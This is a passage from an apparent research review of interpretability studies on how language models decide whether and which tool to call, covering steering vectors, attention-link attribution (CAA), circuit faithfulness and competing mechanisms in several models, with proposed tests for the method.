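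The direction of the change matters as well as its size, but random vectors can also trigger tool calls. In a separate control, adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 led to calls on 18.7% of discussion requests, compared with at most 0.3% at layers 22, 23 and 25. Some decisions are evidently easy to disturb, so it matters more that CAA lacks a comparison with random attention links.

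### Other tools, longer conversations and requests without a verb

To test whether the vector is specific to writing files, Gong and colleagues applied it to prompts with tools for web search, database queries and email. They kept its direction and adjusted its length for each tool. In Qwen3-8B, adding and subtracting it reversed every decision on 100 held-out pairs per tool.

A harder test used conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. For Qwen3-8B, these were telecom conversations with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. The researchers used the vector, without rescaling it, to change the model's state at its next decision. They also tested requests that imply a need for a tool without asking for an action, such as questions that begin "Is it true that".

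For each of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of decisions that the model's own vector reversed. The figures for other tools are averages over adding and subtracting the vector.

| Model | Other tools | τ²-Bench, calls suppressed | τ²-Bench, calls induced | No action verb, calls suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7 | 61.3 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 36.7 | 70.0 | 93.1 |
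| Qwen3-14B | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.1 | 88.4 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 91.3 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 43.0 | 95.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 |

The vector isn't tied to coding or to particular verbs. But when the researchers removed it from Qwen3-8B, the model they studied most closely, almost two-thirds of the tool calls in real conversations still occurred. Something in these longer prompts keeps the model calling tools, and the vector from the coding pairs doesn't capture it. The researchers also measured only whether a call begins, so we don't know whether the induced calls used a sensible tool.

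For requests without an action verb, subtracting a random vector at 1.5 times the original length suppressed 16.2% of calls in Qwen3-8B and 73.8% in Qwen3.5-9B. Subtracting the tool-call vector at the same length suppressed all calls in Qwen3.5-9B, but most of that effect may depend little on the vector's direction.

### A default that some requests suppress

Gong and colleagues argue that the format template gives the model a default tendency to call the tool, and that requests for a discussion suppress this tendency. The tool definition seems to make suppression possible. For discussion requests, the average probability of a call is 0.004 with the full prompt, 0.41 without the tool definition, and 0.995 with only the format template.

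The default also depends on the user's message. Greetings and unrelated questions never led to a call. A programming task with no verb in front of it led to a call in 32.3% of cases, and one with a neutral verb such as "handle" did so in 86.7%.

The difference between action and discussion requests along the tool-call vector is close to zero for the first fifteen layers and grows sharply in layers 20 to 23. MLPs contribute 77.7% of the difference in those later layers, and attention heads contribute the rest. Transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a sum of simpler parts, split the MLP outputs into features. Features more active on discussion requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on action requests. Turning off the five strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on discussion requests from 3.0% to 25.5%, while turning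 off random features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%.

This is good evidence that the model actively suppresses calls. The claim that action verbs mostly leave the default alone has weaker support. In one set of 300 tasks, the average probability of a call was 0.855 with a neutral verb, 0.9993 with an action verb and 0.008 with a discussion verb. Because 0.855 has little room to rise, the increase in probability can understate the action verb's effect. In log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the averages are about 1.8, 7.3 and −4.8, so an action verb raises the log-odds by 5.5 and a discussion verb lowers them by 6.6. These figures are rough because they are calculated from averages, but they suggest that both kinds of verb shift the decision by similar amounts.

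### Which tool the model picks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, study which of several tools the model calls. They average the residual stream at the last token of the prompt over two or three example requests for each tool, which gives a tool vector $\bar h_t$. To predict which tool a new request needs, they find the tool vector closest to the request's own state. To switch the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they add a multiple of the difference between the two vectors:

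$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\bar h_b - \bar h_a)$$

The main test used 15 invented tools and eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The tools form 210 ordered pairs to switch between. Steering at the last layer produced the full name of the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs.

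The method works less well on real tools. The eight models switched correctly in 47% to 77% of pairs on an airline task, 10% to 77% on a retail task and 23% to 37% on ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces. ToolBench groups these interfaces by domain, such as finance. Steering often reached the right domain, but in the sampled pairs it never switched between two interfaces in the same domain.

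Much of this failure comes from tools whose names begin with the same token. Steering at the last layer affects only the first token the model writes, so it can't separate these tools. In the store example, the names of the Nintendo and PlayStation tools both begin with "check", so this version of the method could not switch between them, even if the model represents them very differently.

Steering at the last layer might also only raise the score of the target tool's name. To test this, Wu and colleagues compared the difference between tool vectors with a direction built only from the weights that produce the tool names. This output direction switched at least as many calls at the last layer, but the difference between tool vectors switched more in the middle layers of three models. Removing the part of that difference that lies along the output directions of all fifteen tools preserved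 92% to 100% of the switches at the best middle layers, but left at most 2 of the 210 at the last layer. The middle layers therefore contain information about the choice of tool beyond a preference for a word.

Being able to read the right tool from the model's state is weaker evidence. A separate text-embedding model that sees only the user's request predicts the tool about as well, so the prediction may reflect the topic of the request. The tool vectors are still useful for predicting errors. On four models, calls were more likely to be wrong when the request was about equally close to two tool vectors. This signal ranked a wrong call as riskier than a correct one in 61% to 78% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so these figures are uncertain.

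None of this evidence tests the two pathways directly. In the experiments with invented tools, the prompt already contains the beginning of a call, so the model can't respond without making one. A model could represent that the Nintendo tool is the closest one available and still fail to detect that it is useless.

### One direction for calling, or one per tool?

Gong and colleagues' transfer results suggest that different tools share a direction for starting a call. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, found less uniform results across tools. They had five models write each step under a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". For each tool, they subtracted the average state at the tool's heading from the average state at the reasoning heading, and added the difference to the model's state when it was about to choose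 its next heading. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut code calls on maths problems from 1.93 to 0.35 per question, while accuracy fell only from 51.0% to 48.3%. On questions that need current information, it cut searches from 2.05 to 1.50 per question, and accuracy fell from 56% to 45%.

The vectors for code, search and asking the user had cosine similarities between 0.32 and 0.64, which Chen and colleagues interpret as largely distinct signatures for each tool. But all three vectors begin from a reasoning average, and this alone makes them similar. Suppose the reasoning state $r$ and two tool states $c$ and $s$ have the same length and are at right angles to one another. Then

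$$\cos(r - c,\; r - s) = \frac{r^\top r}{\lVert r - c\rVert\,\lVert r - s\rVert} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The observed values are therefore compatible with tool states that have nothing in common, and the part the vectors share may represent only the end of reasoning. Applying one tool's vector to another tool is a better test. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), the same researchers did this in Qwen3-4B. A single vector, extracted from prompts with several tools, controlled the call rate for a search engine, a calculator and Python.

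The additional searches concentrated on questions about obscure subjects, which the model couldn't answer by itself. So pushing every prompt in the same direction can still have a selective effect, because the model's other computations determine which prompts are close to the threshold. Rebalancing the pathways in CAA could work the same way, so stopping more wrong calls than correct ones doesn't prove that the selected links carry information about relevance.

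Chen and colleagues also found that the easiest direction to read a decision from isn't necessarily the best one for changing it. In Llama-3.1-70B, a trained classifier separated code headings from reasoning headings perfectly. Steering along the classifier's direction left the model making 1.235 tool calls per maths problem, compared with 0.235 when steering along the difference between averages.

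### How the findings fit CAA

Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, replacing "save" with "explore" changes the user's goal but not the other details of the request. A file-writing tool is useful for saving but not for exploring, while the file name fits the same parameter in both requests. Gong and colleagues' contrast is therefore closest to CAA's semantic contrast, except that the request changes instead of the tool.

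They also ran one experiment that varies both the verb and the tool. Qwen3-8B called the file-writing tool on 100% of requests that began with "write" and 4% of those that began with "review". With a tool for submitting reviews, the figures were 34% and 100%. The effect of the verb thus depends on the tool, as expected if the model compares the request with what the tool does. But neither this experiment nor SABEval rules out a simpler explanation, that the model matches the verb to the same word in the tool's name.

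The two studies agree most closely on refusal. In both, the model refuses because something suppresses a call the model would otherwise make. CAA's semantic pathway lies mostly in layers 12 to 25 of Qwen3-8B, which overlap the layers where the suppressing features are active. Attention could bring the request and the tool together for comparison, and the MLPs could turn the result into a decision at the last token. This account is plausible, but neither group has applied its method to the other's prompts.

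The papers agree less about what promotes a call. Liu and colleagues attribute calls to a match between details and parameters. But a prompt with only the format template also leads to calls, even though it has no parameters to match. Fitting parameters may therefore remove a reason to refuse instead of adding a reason to call. If so, replacing `region` with `include_dlc` lowers the call rate because the mismatch triggers suppression. CAA clips negative scores, which would hide such a mechanism.

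Both studies also find that the format text plays a role in Qwen3, though it may not be the same role. When Gong and colleagues added the tool-call vector to discussion requests, the contributions of their three format-reading heads to the tool-call logit rose almost to their level on action requests. One head's contribution rose from 11.1 to 24.4, compared with 24.6 on action requests. The model can therefore read the format as a result of deciding to call a tool, though CAA's earlier links to the output instruction may work differently.

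### What directions and attention links can show

A direction summarises the state of the decision at one position, whichever components produced it, including MLPs, which CAA doesn't score. Gong and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 at the last token of discussion requests with those from the matching action requests, and the call rate rose from 3% to 95%. When they then restored only the part of the layer-24 state that lies along the tool-call vector, the rate fell to 0%. When they instead restored everything except that part, the rate was 99.5%. These MLPs therefore affect the decision almost entirely through a single direction.

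Directions are also convenient when prompts don't align. Every prompt has a last token, where the model makes its choice, so researchers can add the same vector there whether the prompt has 300 tokens or 15,000, without matching or labelling any other tokens.

A direction can't show where the information came from. Suppose the model refuses to call the Nintendo tool because that tool checks the wrong store, and refuses to call another tool because a required value is missing. The two prompts could score the same along the tool-call vector, while attention links could distinguish them by the spans involved. But a link doesn't show what information the head moves. The same head could attend equally strongly to a suitable and an unsuitable tool and move opposite information in each case.

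Tests by Gong and colleagues suggest that the 23 links in each of CAA's pathways could be effective places to intervene without being a complete or unique explanation. The team ranked the connections between components in Qwen3-8B on 100 pairs of equal length, then kept only the highest-ranked ones active. Keeping 1,000 connections recovered none of the difference between calls and refusals, while keeping 100,000 recovered 81%. In another test, they copied the outputs of 18 selected components from action requests into discussion requests. This recovered nearly all of the difference, but random sets of 18 components also recovered 98% of it on average.

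### Results that would contradict the two pathways

Researchers could test CAA's labels directly by measuring both pathways on Gong and colleagues' "save" and "explore" requests, without selecting new links. The semantic pathway should support refusal more strongly on "explore", while the structural pathway should stay about the same, because the details and the parameters don't change. If the structural pathway weakened just as clearly, it would be following the decision instead of matching details to parameters.

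The prompt with only a format template is another test, because a structural pathway that matches parameters should contribute little to the call there. If the pathway's links to the output instruction supported the call as strongly as they do with a fitting tool, those links would be part of the general tendency to call a tool.

If a poorly fitting parameter and an irrelevant tool activated the same suppressing features, that would also be evidence against two competing pathways. Researchers could then turn those features off and check whether substituting a parameter still lowers the call rate. If it didn't, a single default that both cases suppress through the same features would explain the results more simply than separate pathways for refusing and calling.

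Researchers could use the tool-call vector to test whether the pathways meet where Gong and colleagues say the decision forms. They would first confirm that the vector controls calls on SABEval prompts, then scale CAA's links before layer 24 while holding the state along the vector at its original value. If both pathways lost most of their effect, they would be competing over the same state. If either kept its full effect, it would be changing the decision by another route, and the tool-call vector would not be the common endpoint that the combined account requires.

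## Competing pathways and span methods in other tasks

Liu and colleagues test CAA only on refusing irrelevant tools, so evidence from other tasks concerns only two parts of the method. These are adding up scores by span and the idea that two mechanisms inside a model compete over a decision.

### How faithful span-based circuits are

Haklay and colleagues tested whether circuits built from span totals reproduce the full model's behaviour on three tasks. They used GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B for indirect object identification. They used only GPT-2 small for completing a year with a larger number, because Llama-3-8B splits four-digit years into three digits plus one and got every example wrong. The third task, Winobias, tests for gender stereotypes. Llama-3-8B is given a sentence such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them" and must complete another sentence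 saying who "she" is. It gives the stereotyped answer (here "nurse") on 64.8% of such prompts and the correct one (here "doctor") on 34.5%. The researchers kept the prompts that produced the stereotyped answer, to find the parts of the model behind the bias.

For each task, they built circuits from 500 examples and tested them on 500 others by ablating every connection outside the circuit. They used two measures of faithfulness:

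$$F_S(C) = \frac{M(C)}{M(\mathcal{M})}, \qquad F_H(C) = \mathbb{I}\{C_T = \mathcal{M}_T\}$$

Soft faithfulness $F_S$ divides the circuit's value on the output metric by the full model's value. Hard faithfulness $F_H$ is 1 if the circuit and the model predict the same next token, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both put "Mary" 3 logits above "John", but the circuit's most likely token is "the" and the model's is not. Soft faithfulness is then 1 and hard faithfulness is 0. Haklay and colleagues consider the hard measure closer to the model's actual behaviour.

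On the year task, circuits that distinguish positions had orders of magnitude fewer connections than position-blind ones and were about as faithful. They also reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes in the other comparisons. Part of the difference in size arises because a position-blind circuit must include each selected connection at every position. In a 12-token prompt, a connection that is useful at only one position must also be included at the other eleven.

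Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as human ones, provided that the language model was told which tokens the model under study was sensitive to. On the year task, the difference from the human schema was not significant, and leaving out the sensitivity information mattered mainly for small circuits. For name completion in Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the human schema, which researchers had developed for GPT-2 small. The best spans may therefore depend on the model as well as the text. CAA takes its spans from the chat template without checking which tokens the model is sensitive to.

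These results support labelling tokens by role, but they provide less evidence about spans as long as a tool definition. On the year task, the human schema gives each of the 12 tokens its own span, so grouping loses nothing. The name sentences have nine spans, most of them a single word. Winobias has longer spans, such as "had too many of them", but its prompts come from only 33 pairs of templates. CAA's tool definition can cover a hundred tokens with several different functions.

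The experiments also test whether the selected parts are enough to produce the behaviour. No one has tested this for CAA's pathways, because Liu and colleagues change a few links and leave the rest of the model running.

Schemas handle length differences between examples, but the ablation still needs replacement values. For Winobias, these were averages over several kinds of prompt. A span-based contrast could replace those averages by comparing each prompt containing "she" with the same prompt containing "he", where the stereotype favours the correct answer. These pairs also align token for token, so researchers could check the contrast against activation patching.

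### Facts against a contradicting context

An earlier study, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), examined how recalled facts compete with the text of the prompt in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" from the context or recall "Apple" from its training. On 10,000 prompts of this kind, it favoured the answer from the context 96% of the time.

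To find the responsible heads, the researchers converted each head's output at the last token directly into logits and compared its support for the two answers. In layer 9, two of the twelve heads account for 65% of the layer's net support for the copied answer. One head in layer 10 and one in layer 11 favor the other answer, and together they account for almost 70% of the network's total opposition to the copied answer.

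The influential copying and opposing heads attend mainly to "Google", even though early layers add information about the product at "iPhone". The two opposing heads each lower the logit of "Google" by about 1.1, and they support "Apple" less than the average head in their layers does. The model therefore gives the recalled fact mostly when these heads suppress the copied answer, not when they promote the fact.

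An attention map can't distinguish copying heads from opposing heads, because both attend strongly from the same target token to the same source token. CAA's scores could distinguish them because the scores are signed. Zeroing a copying head's weight on "Google" should make "Google" less likely, while zeroing an opposing head's weight should make it more likely.

However, the sign of a link's effect is not enough to justify a label. Someone who selected links for favouring "Apple" might call them the factual pathway, but its two strongest heads don't supply the fact. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had already identified both as suppressing copying. CAA's semantic pathway could be mislabelled in the same way if its links suppress calls without detecting whether the tool is relevant.

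Ortu and colleagues also tested the opposing heads by multiplying the attention weight from the last token to "Google" by 5 in both heads, leaving the other weights unchanged, as Liu and colleagues later did with whole links. The recalled answer was then the more likely of the two candidates on 50% of prompts, up from 4%, although they had changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention weights. In Pythia-6.9B, scaling three weights raised the rate from 30% to 50%. These rates only compare the two candidates, so "Apple" can rank higher merely because "Google" has become less likely.

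The method compares two possible answers within one run and copies nothing between runs, so it needs no aligned counterfactual. The researchers still used a single template and kept only one-token answers, which gave each role an identifiable position. Labelled spans could remove the one-token restriction, because the whole answer in the context could be one span. The two answers would only have to begin with different tokens.

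### Reliable and unreliable heads for closing parentheses

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes competition among many heads that serve the same function with different reliability, rather than between two sides with distinct functions. The task is to close the parentheses in a line of code, such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three. The seven models tested have 124 million to 7 billion parameters and separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses. All of them succeeded when the line needed one or two, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% when the line needed four.

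The researchers again converted the outputs of single heads and MLP neurons into logits. They called a component's mechanism sound if the component ranked the right token first among the four at least 70% of the time, for more than one number of parentheses. Such components are rare. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, 27 pass the threshold for only one number of parentheses, six for two and one for all four. The last was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. Most components raise the logits of right and wrong tokens together.

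The intervention, RASTEER, ranks the heads by reliability and multiplies the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on the four-parenthesis task from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening twenty heads in each of three larger models raised Llama2-7b's score on HumanEval, a test of general programming, from 11.6% to 17.1%, but had little effect on the other two models' scores. On the four-parenthesis task, the method worked in GPT-2 medium but failed in GPT-2 small, even though the two models' heads looked about equally reliable.

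These gains show that the models contain the right answer even when they give the wrong one. They are weaker evidence that faulty mechanisms cause the errors, because strengthening the reliable heads would also help if those heads were too weak. Weakening only the unreliable heads would test the faulty-mechanism explanation more directly.

Two further experiments bear on CAA. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, so a set of links that controls a decision may be one of several that could. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also strengthening five heads that matter at earlier positions cut it to 4%. Those five came from a circuit that Rai and colleagues had found by activation patching. Strengthening a component can therefore lower accuracy even when the component is important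 to the task, so the effect of scaling a link isn't a direct measure of its importance.

Each number of parentheses has one prompt template, in which only the printed number changes. RASTEER scores components at the last token, so prompts with different numbers of parentheses don't have to align. A span-based contrast could also show which parts of the prompt the reliable heads read from. CodeLlama's best head, for example, attends mainly to the name of the first function that is still open. But a line with four open calls has more parts than a line with three, and the method requires every prompt to have the same spans. Researchers could label the outermost call and group the inner ones, but they could then no longer tell the inner calls apart.

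### Names against descriptions in an encoder

The closest parallel to CAA's two pathways comes from a model that doesn't generate text. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a description of when it applies. Laya puts a marker token in front of each option and scores the option from the marker's final state. Unlike the language models in the other experiments, Laya lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

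To make names and descriptions conflict, the researchers paired each name with another option's description. On 951 synthetic questions, the released model chose the option with the correct name 52.7% of the time and the one with the correct description 29.8% of the time. A version they fine-tuned on similar questions chose the option with the correct name 58.8% of the time. Another version, whose fine-tuning data included questions with altered names, did so only 10.9% of the time.

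They then stopped certain tokens from attending to others, in all heads of four consecutive layers at a time. The table shows the results of doing this in layers 14 to 17 of the ordinary fine-tuned version, which has 28 layers. The middle column covers 160 questions with two sets of options that were not used to choose the layers.

| Attention blocked | Followed the misplaced name (%) | Correct with original names (%) |
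|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 90.3 |
| Marker to its option's name | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Marker to its option's description | 90.6 | 88.4 |
| Marker to the text | 76.2 | 90.3 |
| Marker to other options | 71.9 | 90.3 |
| Marker to the question | 75.0 | 90.9 |

Blocking names and blocking descriptions have opposite effects, which is good evidence that the two compete at the markers. CAA's pathways also have opposite effects, but those follow from how the pathways were selected. Here the researchers defined the groups by what the marker reads, not by which answer the links favour, so selection doesn't explain the result. The other rows also show that removing attention from these layers doesn't by itself change the answer much.

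The intervention blocks attention to the name before the softmax, which also raises the weight on the description. The drop from 75.0% to 19.4% may therefore reflect both the loss of information from the name and increased attention to the description. Zeroing the same weights after the softmax, as CAA's definition of importance requires, would separate these effects.

Layers 14 to 17 do not contain the whole route. When the researchers deleted all descriptions, the fine-tuned version still answered 83.8% of questions correctly from the names. Blocking the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered this to 61.5%, and blocking them in every layer lowered it to 12.7%. A marker can evidently get the name in other layers when no description competes with it.

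The version trained with altered names gives some evidence of what happens when fine-tuning corrects such a bias. On a sample of 320 questions, it followed the misplaced name 11.2% of the time, but 55.9% of the time when the researchers blocked the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. They conclude that the model still uses the names but that the descriptions outweigh them. Any model able to use names might rely on them when the descriptions are blocked, so this result mainly shows that the names remain available. Blocking the names instead lowered the rate from 11.2% to 4.7%, a smaller change but more direct evidence that names and descriptions still compete.

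The same comparison could show how fine-tuning affected Qwen3-8B's wrong tool calls. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the bias towards tools with fitting parameters comes from general training or from training on tool use. Testing the pathways in a model before and after each kind of training would help answer that. Researchers could also weaken the semantic pathway in the version fine-tuned to refuse irrelevant tools and see whether the wrong calls return.

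Khan and colleagues also found that the model uses many heads to read names. Replacing the output of the most influential head with its average changed how often the model followed names by only 8.8 percentage points. Doing so for the ten most influential heads lowered the rate on the held-out option sets from 75.0% to 66.9%. CAA usually keeps a number of links equal to 2% of the model's heads, which would be nine here. If the links are spread as widely as the heads, nine links would miss most of the mechanism.

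Attention weights were again a poor guide to the effects of individual heads. Across groups of four layers, the share of markers' attention that went to names correlated at 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. But across the 448 heads, a head's attention to names correlated at only 0.01 with the effect of removing that head.

Blocking attention required only labels for the tokens' roles, but patching required the two inputs to align token by token. The researchers copied states from the run with the original names into the run with misplaced names. They could do this for name tokens only where both names had the same length, which was true of 86% of the options. A span-based contrast would cover the remaining 14%. Its links would need labels such as "from a marker to its own option's name", because the questions have between three and twelve options and so don't share a fixed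 list of spans.

Laya would also be a practical model for checking CAA's estimates. Measuring the exact effect of each of the 448 heads reading its own option's name, and separately its description, on 320 questions would take about 287,000 runs of a small model on inputs of around 100 tokens. The results might not carry over to models that generate text. Also, a language model wrote all of the questions.

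### What a test on a second task would need

A useful second task would have a partly known answer, so that researchers could notice if CAA were wrong. The task of Ortu and colleagues meets this condition. GPT-2 small predicts one of two known tokens at the end of the prompt, and previous work has identified heads that copy the answer from the context and heads that suppress it.

The task would need two factors that researchers can vary independently. One could be whether the context is about the product in the question. Replacing "iPhone was developed by Google" with "Windows was developed by Google" should make "Google" a worse answer to the question about the iPhone. The other could be whether the model learned the answer in training, which researchers could change by using an invented product name in both the context and the question. Combining the two factors gives four conditions, including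 one in which neither the context nor the model's training favours an answer. The product names would differ in length, so span labels would be necessary.

As in the tool-calling experiments, each contrast would use the pairs on which the decision changes. GPT-2 small favors the recalled answer on only 4% of the 10,000 prompts, but Ortu and colleagues drew those prompts from a pool of 219,180. If the rate holds for the whole pool, it contains nearly 9,000 such prompts. The final test should also include pairs on which the decision stays the same, because a link that responds to a factor should respond on those pairs too.

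CAA should then give high scores to the links through which the known heads read the answer in the context. The method that identified those heads measures only direct effects on the logits, so exact ablation should serve as a second standard. With seven spans, GPT-2 small has 4,032 links, and zeroing each one on 100 prompts would take about 400,000 short runs. This would reveal important links that the gradient estimate missed.

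Researchers should select links on different material from the final test. Liu and colleagues kept tool templates separate, and Khan and colleagues kept sets of options separate. The test examples for parentheses differed from the training examples only in the number inside the call, which is a much easier kind of transfer. For facts, researchers could select links on sentences about developers and test them on sentences about capitals or languages. They would also need to compare the selected links with matched random links and with a ranking that uses no contrast, two comparisons missing from the tool-calling experiments.

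Writing predictions in advance would make the labels easier to reject. Khan and colleagues wrote twelve, and nine failed. For example, they expected Laya to read names in the first third of its layers but found the effect in the middle. For CAA, one prediction might be that links labelled as recalling facts lose their effect when the product is fictional. If those links still suppressed "Google" as much, the label would be wrong, no matter how well scaling them changed the answer.

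Short factual prompts can't show whether CAA works on long, varied ones, so it should next be tested on a harder task. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied models that apply a list of rules step by step. The worked examples in the prompt demonstrate one of two search strategies, which sometimes call for different next steps. To patch activations between prompts with different strategies, the researchers paired only worked examples with reasoning of equal length. A contrast by span could also include examples of unequal length, and its results could be checked against activation patching on the equal-length pairs.

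In their work on that task, Nguyen and colleagues also tested for side effects. When they disabled the heads they had found, performance fell sharply on two deductive reasoning benchmarks but only slightly on MMLU. A test of CAA should make the same comparison. It should also include prompts on which each strategy is the right one, since an intervention that always favours one strategy could otherwise look like an improvement.
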